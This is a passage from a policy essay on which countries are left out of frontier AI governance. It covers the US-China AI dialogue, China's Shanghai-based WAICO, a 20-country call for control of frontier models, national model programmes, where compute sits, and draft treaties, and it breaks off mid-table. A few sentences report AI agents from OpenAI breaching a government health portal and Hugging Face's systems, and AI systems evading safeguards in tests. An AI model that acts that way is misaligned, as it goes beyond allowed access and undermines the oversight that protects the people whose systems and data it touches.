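No binding international agreement limits frontier AI, so a country that trains its own model today is not breaking one, and a leader who signs a declaration gives up very little. Governments' conduct so far therefore shows only what they want and what they are preparing for. Still, unlike the students and farmers in the experiments, these governments would have to comply with any future rules, and they have had several chances to join, refuse or copy what the leading powers do.

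### Who is left out, and of what

In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, published the most widely quoted count of who takes part in AI governance. It looked at seven initiatives that had begun outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD
- the AI principles of the G20
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- a statement by G7 ministers
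- the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention
- the declaration of the Bletchley safety summit in 2023
- the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit in 2024

Seven countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States) had taken part in all of the AI governance initiatives surveyed. Another 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none. This figure is now often used to argue for new forums. A commentary in ECNS (2026), a Chinese state-run news site, uses it to support an organisation China has just founded in Shanghai.

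The count measures participation rather than decision-making power. Most of the seven initiatives produced statements of principle, and none gave participants a vote on whether a company may train or release a model. Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration, so it is not among the 118, but it had no more control over the next American model than Tanzania, which is among them. Only the United States and China have direct legal power over the frontier companies, although the European Union can set conditions for selling models in its market. Nearly all of the 75 countries that joined at least one initiative are therefore also excluded from decisions about frontier models.

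### The US-China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 23–25 September 2026 and agreed to hold a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, named with Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that officials would discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with a session due in November, and that the two governments would set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Neither president promised to slow AI development. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its work to China because the United States led by a year or more.

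The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and took more than two years to agree on a warning channel, even though supporters of small groups expect them to decide quickly and two countries are the smallest group possible. They have not said publicly which incidents should trigger the channel. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, points out that the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, while AI incidents have no shared definition. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear.

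It is doubtful that the November session took place as planned. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that work had begun with "establishing a new dialogue" and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day Bessent reported a more specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should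 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these reports mentions a session of the dialogue, an agreed threshold for the warning channel or an exchange of testing methods. By contrast, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's commerce ministry gave the date of the first meeting of a new US-China trade board. BigGo Finance's unsigned *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a broader deal, but neither government's account supports it. Most likely, the presidents' conversation served as the November exchange, and the military commitment was its only reported result. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment as Bessent describes it would extend this to all major military operations,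 but the evidence is mostly his word, and he had reason to present the trip as a success.

The US-China dialogue does not yet bind other countries, but it could begin to. Bessent said that later talks might cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Such groups can operate from, or rent computers in, almost any country, so the United States and China would need help from governments that had no part in the talks. The NPT began in a similar way, with the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing that other countries should not have nuclear weapons.

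The warning channel also leaves out countries that have already suffered incidents. VOA reports that Australia said an AI agent from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal. Under a channel between Washington and Beijing, the United States would have to warn China about a serious incident but not Australia. It would probably warn an ally anyway, but the ally would depend on its goodwill.

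### The organisation in Shanghai

China first proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 but did not win formal approval for it then, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote AI cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. Eight more states (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's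 *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories.

China was the first country to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect. It gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so it may have confused the two.

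WAICO is a rival forum, at least to the clubs of rich countries that wrote most of the earlier principles. Its membership fits Adan's prediction that competitors would court the countries left out. Of the eight late-July signatories, all but Georgia seem to have been among the UN's 118. But at least five signatories (Brazil, Georgia, Indonesia, Russia and Serbia) had taken part in one of the seven initiatives, so at most 33 of the 118 can have joined. The other 85 or more, at least 72 per cent, had stayed out even though WAICO courted them and seems to demand little. Exclusion by itself does not lead most governments to seek another forum. Some may have feared American displeasure, and others may lack the officials to staff one.

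The signatories had different motives. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela had faced American sanctions or export restrictions for years, and China was the obvious partner. Poorer members had practical reasons. The organization's objectives include wider access to AI technology and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), and China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years. That offer is modest, at fewer than nine places a year for each of the 118. Brazil had taken part in several of the earlier initiatives, so exclusion can't explain its signature. It more likely wanted good relations with both the United States and China.

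China is a poor example of an excluded state. It hosts frontier developers, signed the Bletchley Declaration, has a veto in the Security Council and holds bilateral talks with Washington. Its stated grievance is about access to technology. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026) reports that in July Xi criticised American restrictions on exports of advanced chips and said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation. More seats in AI forums would not have given China the chips. Rivalry with the United States explains WAICO's founding better than exclusion does.

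The organisation may not give its smaller members much power either. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the agreement lists aims and principles but no voting rule, budget or duties for members, and La Verità reports that a Chinese spokesman said China will run the body for the time being. If China then chooses the staff and pays the bills, a member such as Togo, which had no seat in one great power's forum, will have a seat in a forum run by another. *Waico*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, argues that the organisation could still shape how countries use AI without formal authority. It notes that no member of the G7 or the EU has joined.

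China has a better product than the Soviet Union had with Intersputnik, because Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can download for free. If WAICO helps governments adopt these models, those governments will have less reason to accept American conditions in exchange for American technology. This would raise v, the outside option in the earlier inequality, for WAICO's members, whether or not they think anyone's rules are legitimate.

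### The UN's panel and the Geneva meeting

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 that give all its members some part in AI governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence without recommending policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, in which companies and other groups also take part. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can bind a state. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, shortly before the signing in Shanghai, and the ECNS commentary called it "the first table at which every country has a seat".

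In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach. Two states abstained, and 72, more than a third of the membership, did not vote. Some of those 72 had probably lost their vote by falling behind on their dues, or had too few diplomats to cover every meeting. Even so, the panel was meant partly for countries left out elsewhere, and the low turnout is further evidence that many governments stay quiet because they lack capacity or interest.

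The panel gives states information, which matters for verification because a vote on a test result is useless to a government that can't judge the result. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel said the incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune. A country with no laboratory of its own can now cite that judgement against an American or Chinese laboratory.

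These bodies are only a limited test of Adan's idea that early inclusion builds commitment, because they give poorer states a voice without decision rights. The test will also take years to show a result. If those states later help to enforce a rule they discussed in Geneva, others will still have to work out whether the discussion was the reason. The comparison will be harder because China supports both the UN process and its own organisation. A Chinese spokesman quoted by Yeni Şafak called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance and, in the same answer, said that the UN should have the central role, which is an easy position for a government that belongs to every forum.

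### Twenty governments asking for more control

On 21 September 2026, three days before Trump and Xi began their talks in Washington, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland and Norway organised the call. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21.

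The leaders asked companies to publish safety protocols, test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

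Almost none of these governments has any power over a frontier developer, and they responded by asking for stricter rules. The September signatories would apparently vote to tighten the rules, which counts against the fear that newcomers would vote to weaken them. The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, did not sign.

However, the signatories had little to lose, because the costs of mandatory testing would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates have their own developers, but none at the frontier. The text also commits its signatories only to "explore" an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. A better measure of the signatories' preferences would be whether they fund an inspectorate,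 or open their own data centres to it first.

The signatories are also unrepresentative of the excluded states. Only Bahrain and Kazakhstan seem to have been outside all seven initiatives that the UN's experts examined. Most of the others are rich OECD members, and eight belong to the EU. WAICO's members have so far put more weight on access to technology, and Xi warned in his July speech against stretching the idea of national security, according to The Business Times. If a world body gave every state one vote, the 20 signatories would need 77 more votes for a simple majority of the UN's members, and those would have to come from governments whose main interest is development. To appeal to both groups, the text states that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI.

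Kazakhstan signed both documents. Its deputy prime minister went to Shanghai in July, and its president signed the call in September. So joining the Chinese forum did not make Kazakhstan oppose strict control of frontier models. Members of the nuclear ban treaty likewise stayed in the NPT.

Security concerns best explain the call. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently evaded safeguards during tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation. A state with a seat in the Super Intelligence Dialogue would have the same worry. But exclusion may have shaped the remedy the leaders proposed. An institution that can "convene states" would bring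 their governments into talks when a dangerous system appears, and the United States and China have not promised to include them.

Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea did not sign, and the document does not explain why. Britain's government tests frontier models before release through its AI Security Institute, which gives it access that most of the signatories lack, and France has a leading developer to protect. Britain may not want to annoy Washington, and France may not want to burden a national company, but this is a guess. France was not wholly absent, since Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Five days earlier she had said that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how to support their efforts to pace development, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Governments with a large market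 can go to the companies directly and may need a UN institution less.

### Models made in France, India and the Gulf

Critics of exclusion worry most that states left out will start rival AI programmes, because a new competitor could speed up a race. Many governments now support national models, but they began doing so for reasons that had little to do with whether they had a vote on safety rules.

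France adopted its national AI strategy in 2018, before any of the seven initiatives existed. President Macron argued then that a country that left the field to American and Chinese companies would have to live with their choices on privacy and other matters. France's best-known AI developer, Mistral AI, is a private company founded in 2023 by former Meta and Google researchers. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on systems under French control. When the US government briefly cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models that June, Macron could point to it as an example of the danger he had warned about.

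India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees (some $1.25 billion) over five years. That is less than half a per cent of what American companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. The mission's stated aims were to spread the benefits of AI, strengthen India's position in the field and promote technological self-reliance. In January 2025, a few days after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors with a cheap and capable model, the government invited proposals for Indian foundation models that would handle the country's many languages. Sarvam AI, one of the winners, presented models at the AI summit India hosted in February 2026.

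According to The Tribune, India belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, but has joined neither WAICO nor the September call. India's government has argued that governance must not become a way to preserve the gap in capability. This is close to its old complaint about the nuclear order, but it has acted differently this time. It has joined an American-led group in return for a place in the supply chain, and it is building models for its own market without campaigning publicly against safety rules.

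The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, as part of a plan to reduce its economy's dependence on oil. In 2023 a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi began releasing the Falcon models for anyone to download. When the United States objected to links between the Emirati company G42 and Chinese suppliers, G42 gave up its Chinese holdings, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE used a national programme to become a more valuable partner, and it later also signed the September call.

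In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries by how many advanced American chips they could buy. The Trump administration dropped it four months later, but it provides a rough comparison of three countries with different degrees of access:

| | France | India | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part in the seven initiatives | All seven | At least three | At least one |
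| Chips under the rule of January 2025 | Few limits | Capped | Capped |
| National strategy or mission begins | 2018 | 2024 | 2017 |
| Main stated reason | Independence from foreign companies | Self-reliance and Indian languages | An economy beyond oil |

Exclusion is probably not the main cause of national programmes. France had the least reason of the three states to feel excluded, since it took part in everything and had almost unrestricted access to chips, yet it hosts the strongest independent developer. Money and skilled researchers explain who builds good models, and commerce and fear of dependence explain why governments pay for them. All three programmes began before the chip rule, though the rule and the brief cut-off of June 2026 may have led governments to spend more on them.

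A government might still say it had to build its own AI because others could cut off its access. That is a real grievance about power, but to settle it the French government would want a guarantee of supply, with a penalty for breaking the guarantee, and perhaps a copy of the model on its own machines.

### Refusals, and a test of withheld help

The reactions fall into four kinds, though a single government may show several of them:

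| Reaction | Kind | Main cause | Part played by exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| China founds WAICO | Rival forum | Rivalry and chip controls | Small |
| Sanctioned states join it | Rival forum | Sanctions | Large, but from technology |
| Poorer states join it | Rival forum | Access to training and models | Moderate |
| Twenty governments issue the September call | Demand for stronger common rules | Security | Moderate |
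| France, India and the UAE support their own models | Rival programme | Commerce and dependence | Small |
| The United States votes against the UN panel | Refusal | Freedom of action | None |

The clearest refusals have come from the most powerful governments. The United States opposed the UN panel, and both it and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though they had full access to the negotiation. China, India and France signed. No excluded state has refused an AI rule in a comparable way, mostly because nobody has yet asked one to accept a rule.

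Controls on advanced chips are the nearest thing to such a rule, because the United States writes them but needs other governments' help to make them work. So far some have helped without having a vote on the rules. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or move them through its territory. Both countries depend heavily on American trade and investment, and Malaysia was then negotiating over tariffs, so Miller's account of nuclear sanctions would predict this result.

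On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. It now requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule covers signatories of both the September call (Singapore) and the Shanghai agreement (Indonesia and Brazil). It also covers the two Southeast Asian countries whose governments had already acted against smuggling, and it favours American data-centre companies over theirs.

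These five governments therefore have two reasons to help less: they lost business and they had no say. The rule took effect only on 19 November, and their customs records over the next year or two will be better evidence of whether they help less than their speeches will. If Malaysia's inspections become slacker while Singapore's do not, grievance might be part of the reason. If both keep inspecting as before, American pressure will probably have been enough to keep them helping.

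## What excluded states could do, and how draft agreements plan to hold them

What a government can do about its exclusion depends on its chips, money, factories and territory. Malaysia, for example, could weaken American chip controls by having its customs officers inspect less carefully, but it couldn't build a frontier model in retaliation. Draft AI agreements rest on very different assumptions about how much of each resource excluded states have.

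### Where the computing power is

Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the unit analysts use to measure it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

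Other counts use different methods and find a similar concentration. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts 75 per cent of the performance of known AI clusters in the United States in March 2025 and 15 per cent in China. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures electrical capacity instead, and puts 67 per cent of identified AI data-centre capacity in the United States in 2024 and 93 per cent in the ten largest national markets combined. The other 180 or so countries would then average less than 0.04 per cent each.

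Many of the chips outside the United States belong to American companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A host government can send in inspectors or cut off the electricity, but the owner decides what the chips compute.

Planned sites may change some of this. A list Epoch AI compiled in May 2025 includes sites in South Korea, Saudi Arabia, France and India, and a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. By a very rough estimate, that campus could hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, more than Stanford's count for the whole world. But companies often cut or delay such plans, and American companies would help run the Abu Dhabi site.

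### The price of catching up

According to Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's data, the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. This covers only the hardware and energy that the final run used up. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. India's national AI mission has about a twentieth of that $5 billion each year, and the money has to cover more than computing.

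Epoch points out that if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leaders could repeat their results for a fraction of the cost. But few have tried this at the largest scale so far. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing behind frontier models in the database that Poleg charts.

Governments can also download a model that others have trained. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with enough chips can run and adapt it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber skills. Tests with private questions also tend to show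 a longer lag than public ones. An earlier Epoch study found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card catch up to a given frontier within a year.

An excluded government can therefore use something close to frontier AI without anyone's permission, which limits how much a coalition can threaten to withhold. However, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company. A government that relies on such releases has exchanged an American supplier for a Chinese one, though nobody can take back a file it has already downloaded. Using a model is also much easier than building a better one, so if Washington and Beijing agreed to stop publishing capable models, outsiders would be left with the last version released and would fall further behind for as long as the leaders kept improving theirs.

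### Rivals, suppliers, hosts and the rest

The table sorts states other than the United States and China by what they could do. The categories overlap, and South Korea belongs in the first three.

| Group | Examples | What they could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible rivals | France, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states | Train advanced models, perhaps together | Dependence on foreign chips |
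| Suppliers | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Withhold or redirect machines, materials or memory | Dependence on the United States |
| Hosts and transit states | Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil | Delay inspectors, overlook re-exports | Foreign companies own many of the chips |
| States with little leverage | Most of the others | Vote at the UN, use open models, ignore requests | Few chips, specialists or officials |

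Critics of exclusion most fear the states that could become rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, a two-country pause would be worth having but would not last unless other countries joined.

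Suppliers have the most leverage over the leaders. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese firms make much of the equipment and most of the light-sensitive coatings that chip factories use. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply memory for AI systems (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). Epoch forecasts that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

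But suppliers can't easily use this leverage against the United States. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, American companies write most of the software for designing chips, and all three countries rely on the United States for defence. The suppliers have mostly used their position to support American policy, as when the Netherlands and Japan restricted their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023 after the United States pressed them to.

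Taiwan has more leverage than any of them but less freedom to use it. The Taiwanese company TSMC provides two of the three critical AI chip components that Epoch AI tracks, the advanced wafers and the packaging that joins processors to memory. According to Stanford HAI, TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. But Taiwan has no seat at the UN, and it depends on American support against China, so it could hardly cut off chip supplies to the United States.

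Transit states matter to export controls because restricted chips can pass through their ports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It also estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of about a third of China's total. These figures come close to measuring the cooperation that American controls lacked, but they don't show whether Malaysian officials were unwilling to help or overstretched.

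The great majority of states have little leverage. They can object to an agreement, but this would rarely make it fail, and a coalition that unjustly left them out might face no consequences. The main exception is Adan's example of a biological design tool, since a country with hardly any chips could still fail to stop someone from publishing such a tool.

Market size also gives states leverage, but the table leaves it out because it belongs mainly to the European Union. Emery‑Xu and colleagues observe that even states behind in technology can impose billion-dollar fines on a company like Google. This works while companies lead the field and want foreign customers, but it would work less well if governments took over frontier development for military reasons.

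### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. MIRI, a Californian organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.

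The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, slightly below the scale of many near-frontier models of 2025, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. The treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, because otherwise fewer and fewer chips would be enough to train a dangerous model.

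The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". They want few parties to have a say in changing the terms, to keep the agreement flexible. Suppliers and the strongest potential rivals might therefore get a seat, while hosts and weaker states probably would not. The ozone and Intelsat cases would lead one to expect this, since founders in both made concessions to outsiders who could harm them.

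For everyone else, the draft relies on pressure and on two benefits, security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The pressure begins with export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans, and could go as far as disrupting a foreign programme. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the two powers, if it were very worried about superintelligence, could integrate other developers or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. They also expect most governments to sign willingly once they understand the risks.

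The claim about suppression is plausible for would-be rivals, because they all need chips that TSMC makes and none could easily withstand American and Chinese sanctions at once. An outsider usually escapes one great power by turning to the other, as Cuba and Iran have done, and this treaty would remove that option. The assumption about the two leaders is weaker. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist yet, and the thin results of the US-China dialogue support this.

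The plan would have more trouble with host and transit states, because verification requires so much from them. Intelligence agencies and police in member countries would search for existing chips using company reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the chips, since no remote method is reliable yet. A government that disliked the treaty could comply with all of this slowly. Sanctions are poorly suited to punishing delay, because the coalition would first have to prove that a late report was deliberate. Paying for the inspectors might achieve more, but Scher and colleagues write more about detecting violations than about what a willing host would want in return.

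### A project with 52 per cent of the votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, has the opposite aim. MacAskill wants a group of mostly democratic governments to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He models the project on Intelsat and calls the proposal "Intelsat for AGI". He describes it as unfinished and probably wrong in its details.

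The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which MacAskill says he includes because they are essential to the chip supply chain. He leaves out Taiwan, which matters more to the supply chain than any of them, in the hope that China will join later. Any other country or large company could buy a share and accept the rules. He grants that the list is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

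The shares are as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes follow equity, so the United States, with 52 per cent, would win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The American share of votes might in practice exceed 52 per cent, because companies could hold shares but not vote, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members receive. If only the founders' shares carried votes, the United States would have 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent, which is more than two-thirds. The only check on major decisions would then be the need for six of the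 nine founders to agree, so any four could block one.

Non-members would be in good standing if they had not trained a model with more than 10^27 operations without permission or attacked members, for example by hacking them. Good standing would bring cheap access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise from members not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. Countries that lost it would lose all AI-related trade. The trade cutoff would remain only a threat until a country broke these rules, an approach that Miller's work on nuclear sanctions would support.

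The money would mean much more to small countries than to large ones. Half of the 10 per cent goes to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If all 193 UN members qualified, Togo would own about 0.03 per cent of the project and India about 0.9 per cent. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, Togo would receive about $320 million, roughly 3 per cent of its national income, and India about $9 billion, some 0.2 per cent of its own. India would also own about half as much as the average founder other than the United States, even though the founders include a country as small as New Zealand. A payment scheme like this should work well to keep weak states in the agreement, but it gives India little reason to accept the kind of lower rank it has resented in the nuclear order for more than fifty years.

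Even satisfied non-members would have to trust the founders a great deal. Whether a country is in good standing counts as a major decision, so the countries most affected would have no vote on it. Each founder would keep part of the encrypted model and a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, to prevent the United States from taking over. Non-members would have no such protection, and nothing would enforce the promise about their sovereignty. The terms are interim, and the parties would renegotiate them within five years of building AGI or by 2045. The Europeans gained from renegotiating Intelsat because they had grown stronger in the meantime, but countries that renegotiated this agreement after someone else had built AGI might have grown weaker.

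The proposal treats threats from possible rivals as useful. MacAskill imagines other democracies bargaining with Washington by withholding chip equipment, closing their markets, or starting a joint programme of their own, an "Airbus for AGI". He thinks the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. He also expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would make a rival programme unaffordable for almost everyone. But if costs keep growing 2.4 times a year, the trend Epoch AI found in an older study, they would reach only something like $10–30 billion by 2030, although that method counts only part of the chips' working life towards the cost of each run. A group of rich countries could pay that, which would make the threat of a rival programme more credible than MacAskill needs it to be, and more dangerous if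 the talks failed.

### Chips in return for rules

*Chips for Peace*, which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe published in Lawfare in July 2024, proposes a looser arrangement. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and coordinate to prevent non-members from undercutting these two commitments. The United States and its allies could prevent this because they control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

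O'Keefe's plan offers benefits to those who join and denies them to those who undercut the members. None of its three commitments gives outsiders a vote. The plan should appeal to possible rivals that would rather buy chips than be cut off from them, and to hosts such as the United Arab Emirates, which gave up Chinese suppliers and then received American investment. It offers less to suppliers, which would provide the leverage, unless they belong to the core group that writes the terms.

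The nuclear precedent is partly a warning, because the United States supplied heavy water under Atoms for Peace for the Canadian reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Donors could avoid repeating this by offering access to AI over the internet instead of supplying chips, but governments that want independence would value that access less, as Macron's complaint about the June 2026 cut-off shows.

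Denying chips to excluded states would stop working if countries outside the coalition made good chips in large numbers. Epoch's estimates of Huawei's output show little sign of that so far. An AI data centre that Huawei built in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. Smuggling has supplied China better than any friendly exporter has. A coalition that needs its members' customs officers to stop smuggling still depends on their goodwill.

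### NPT+ and its worry about ranks

Emery‑Xu and colleagues outline NPT+ but do not draft a treaty. It would keep advanced AI within a small club of states and compensate the rest. It is attractive because it needs little consent. Members would keep their own programmes without having to admit intrusive inspectors, and they could restrict exports without their customers' agreement, as the nuclear suppliers did.

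Of the four proposals, this one depends most openly on inequality. Its designers expect countries outside the club to bear heavy economic losses, because the same technology has civilian uses, and to protest if they aren't properly compensated. Access to AI services would help, much as the IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy, and the outsiders might also need security guarantees to ease their fear of falling behind. Emery‑Xu and colleagues still conclude that if only some nations hold transformative AI, there is probably "no way to avoid a stratified international system". They add that small countries are already at the mercy of large ones because AI favours scale, whether or not a treaty formalises this. That is a fair point about power but a weaker answer to grievance, since India objected to the NPT partly because it turned an existing inequality into law.

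Draft agreements also anticipate that members will want to sell to excluded customers, overlook violations by friends, and save the cost of enforcement, and that this pressure will grow as the danger recedes. At the end of the Cold War, the Western allies replaced their strict joint controls on exports to the Soviet bloc with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a weaker system of 42 states. A regime that prevented AI disasters might lose support for the same reason.

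NPT+ would probably hold weak states and many hosts if the compensation arrived. Stafford and Trager, whom Emery‑Xu and colleagues cite, suggest that formal guarantees to share benefits can persuade some weaker states to leave a race. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think the regime would fail if countries could not benefit from AI without having the chips or models that make it dangerous. It would also be inadequate if the temptation to take risks never declined, because members of the club would keep endangering everyone else.

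| Proposal | Votes for outsiders | Benefits | Pressure | Whom it would hold best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Possible seats for states with leverage | Security, permitted AI use | Sanctions, export controls, disruption | Possible rivals, suppliers | Needs active help from many hosts |
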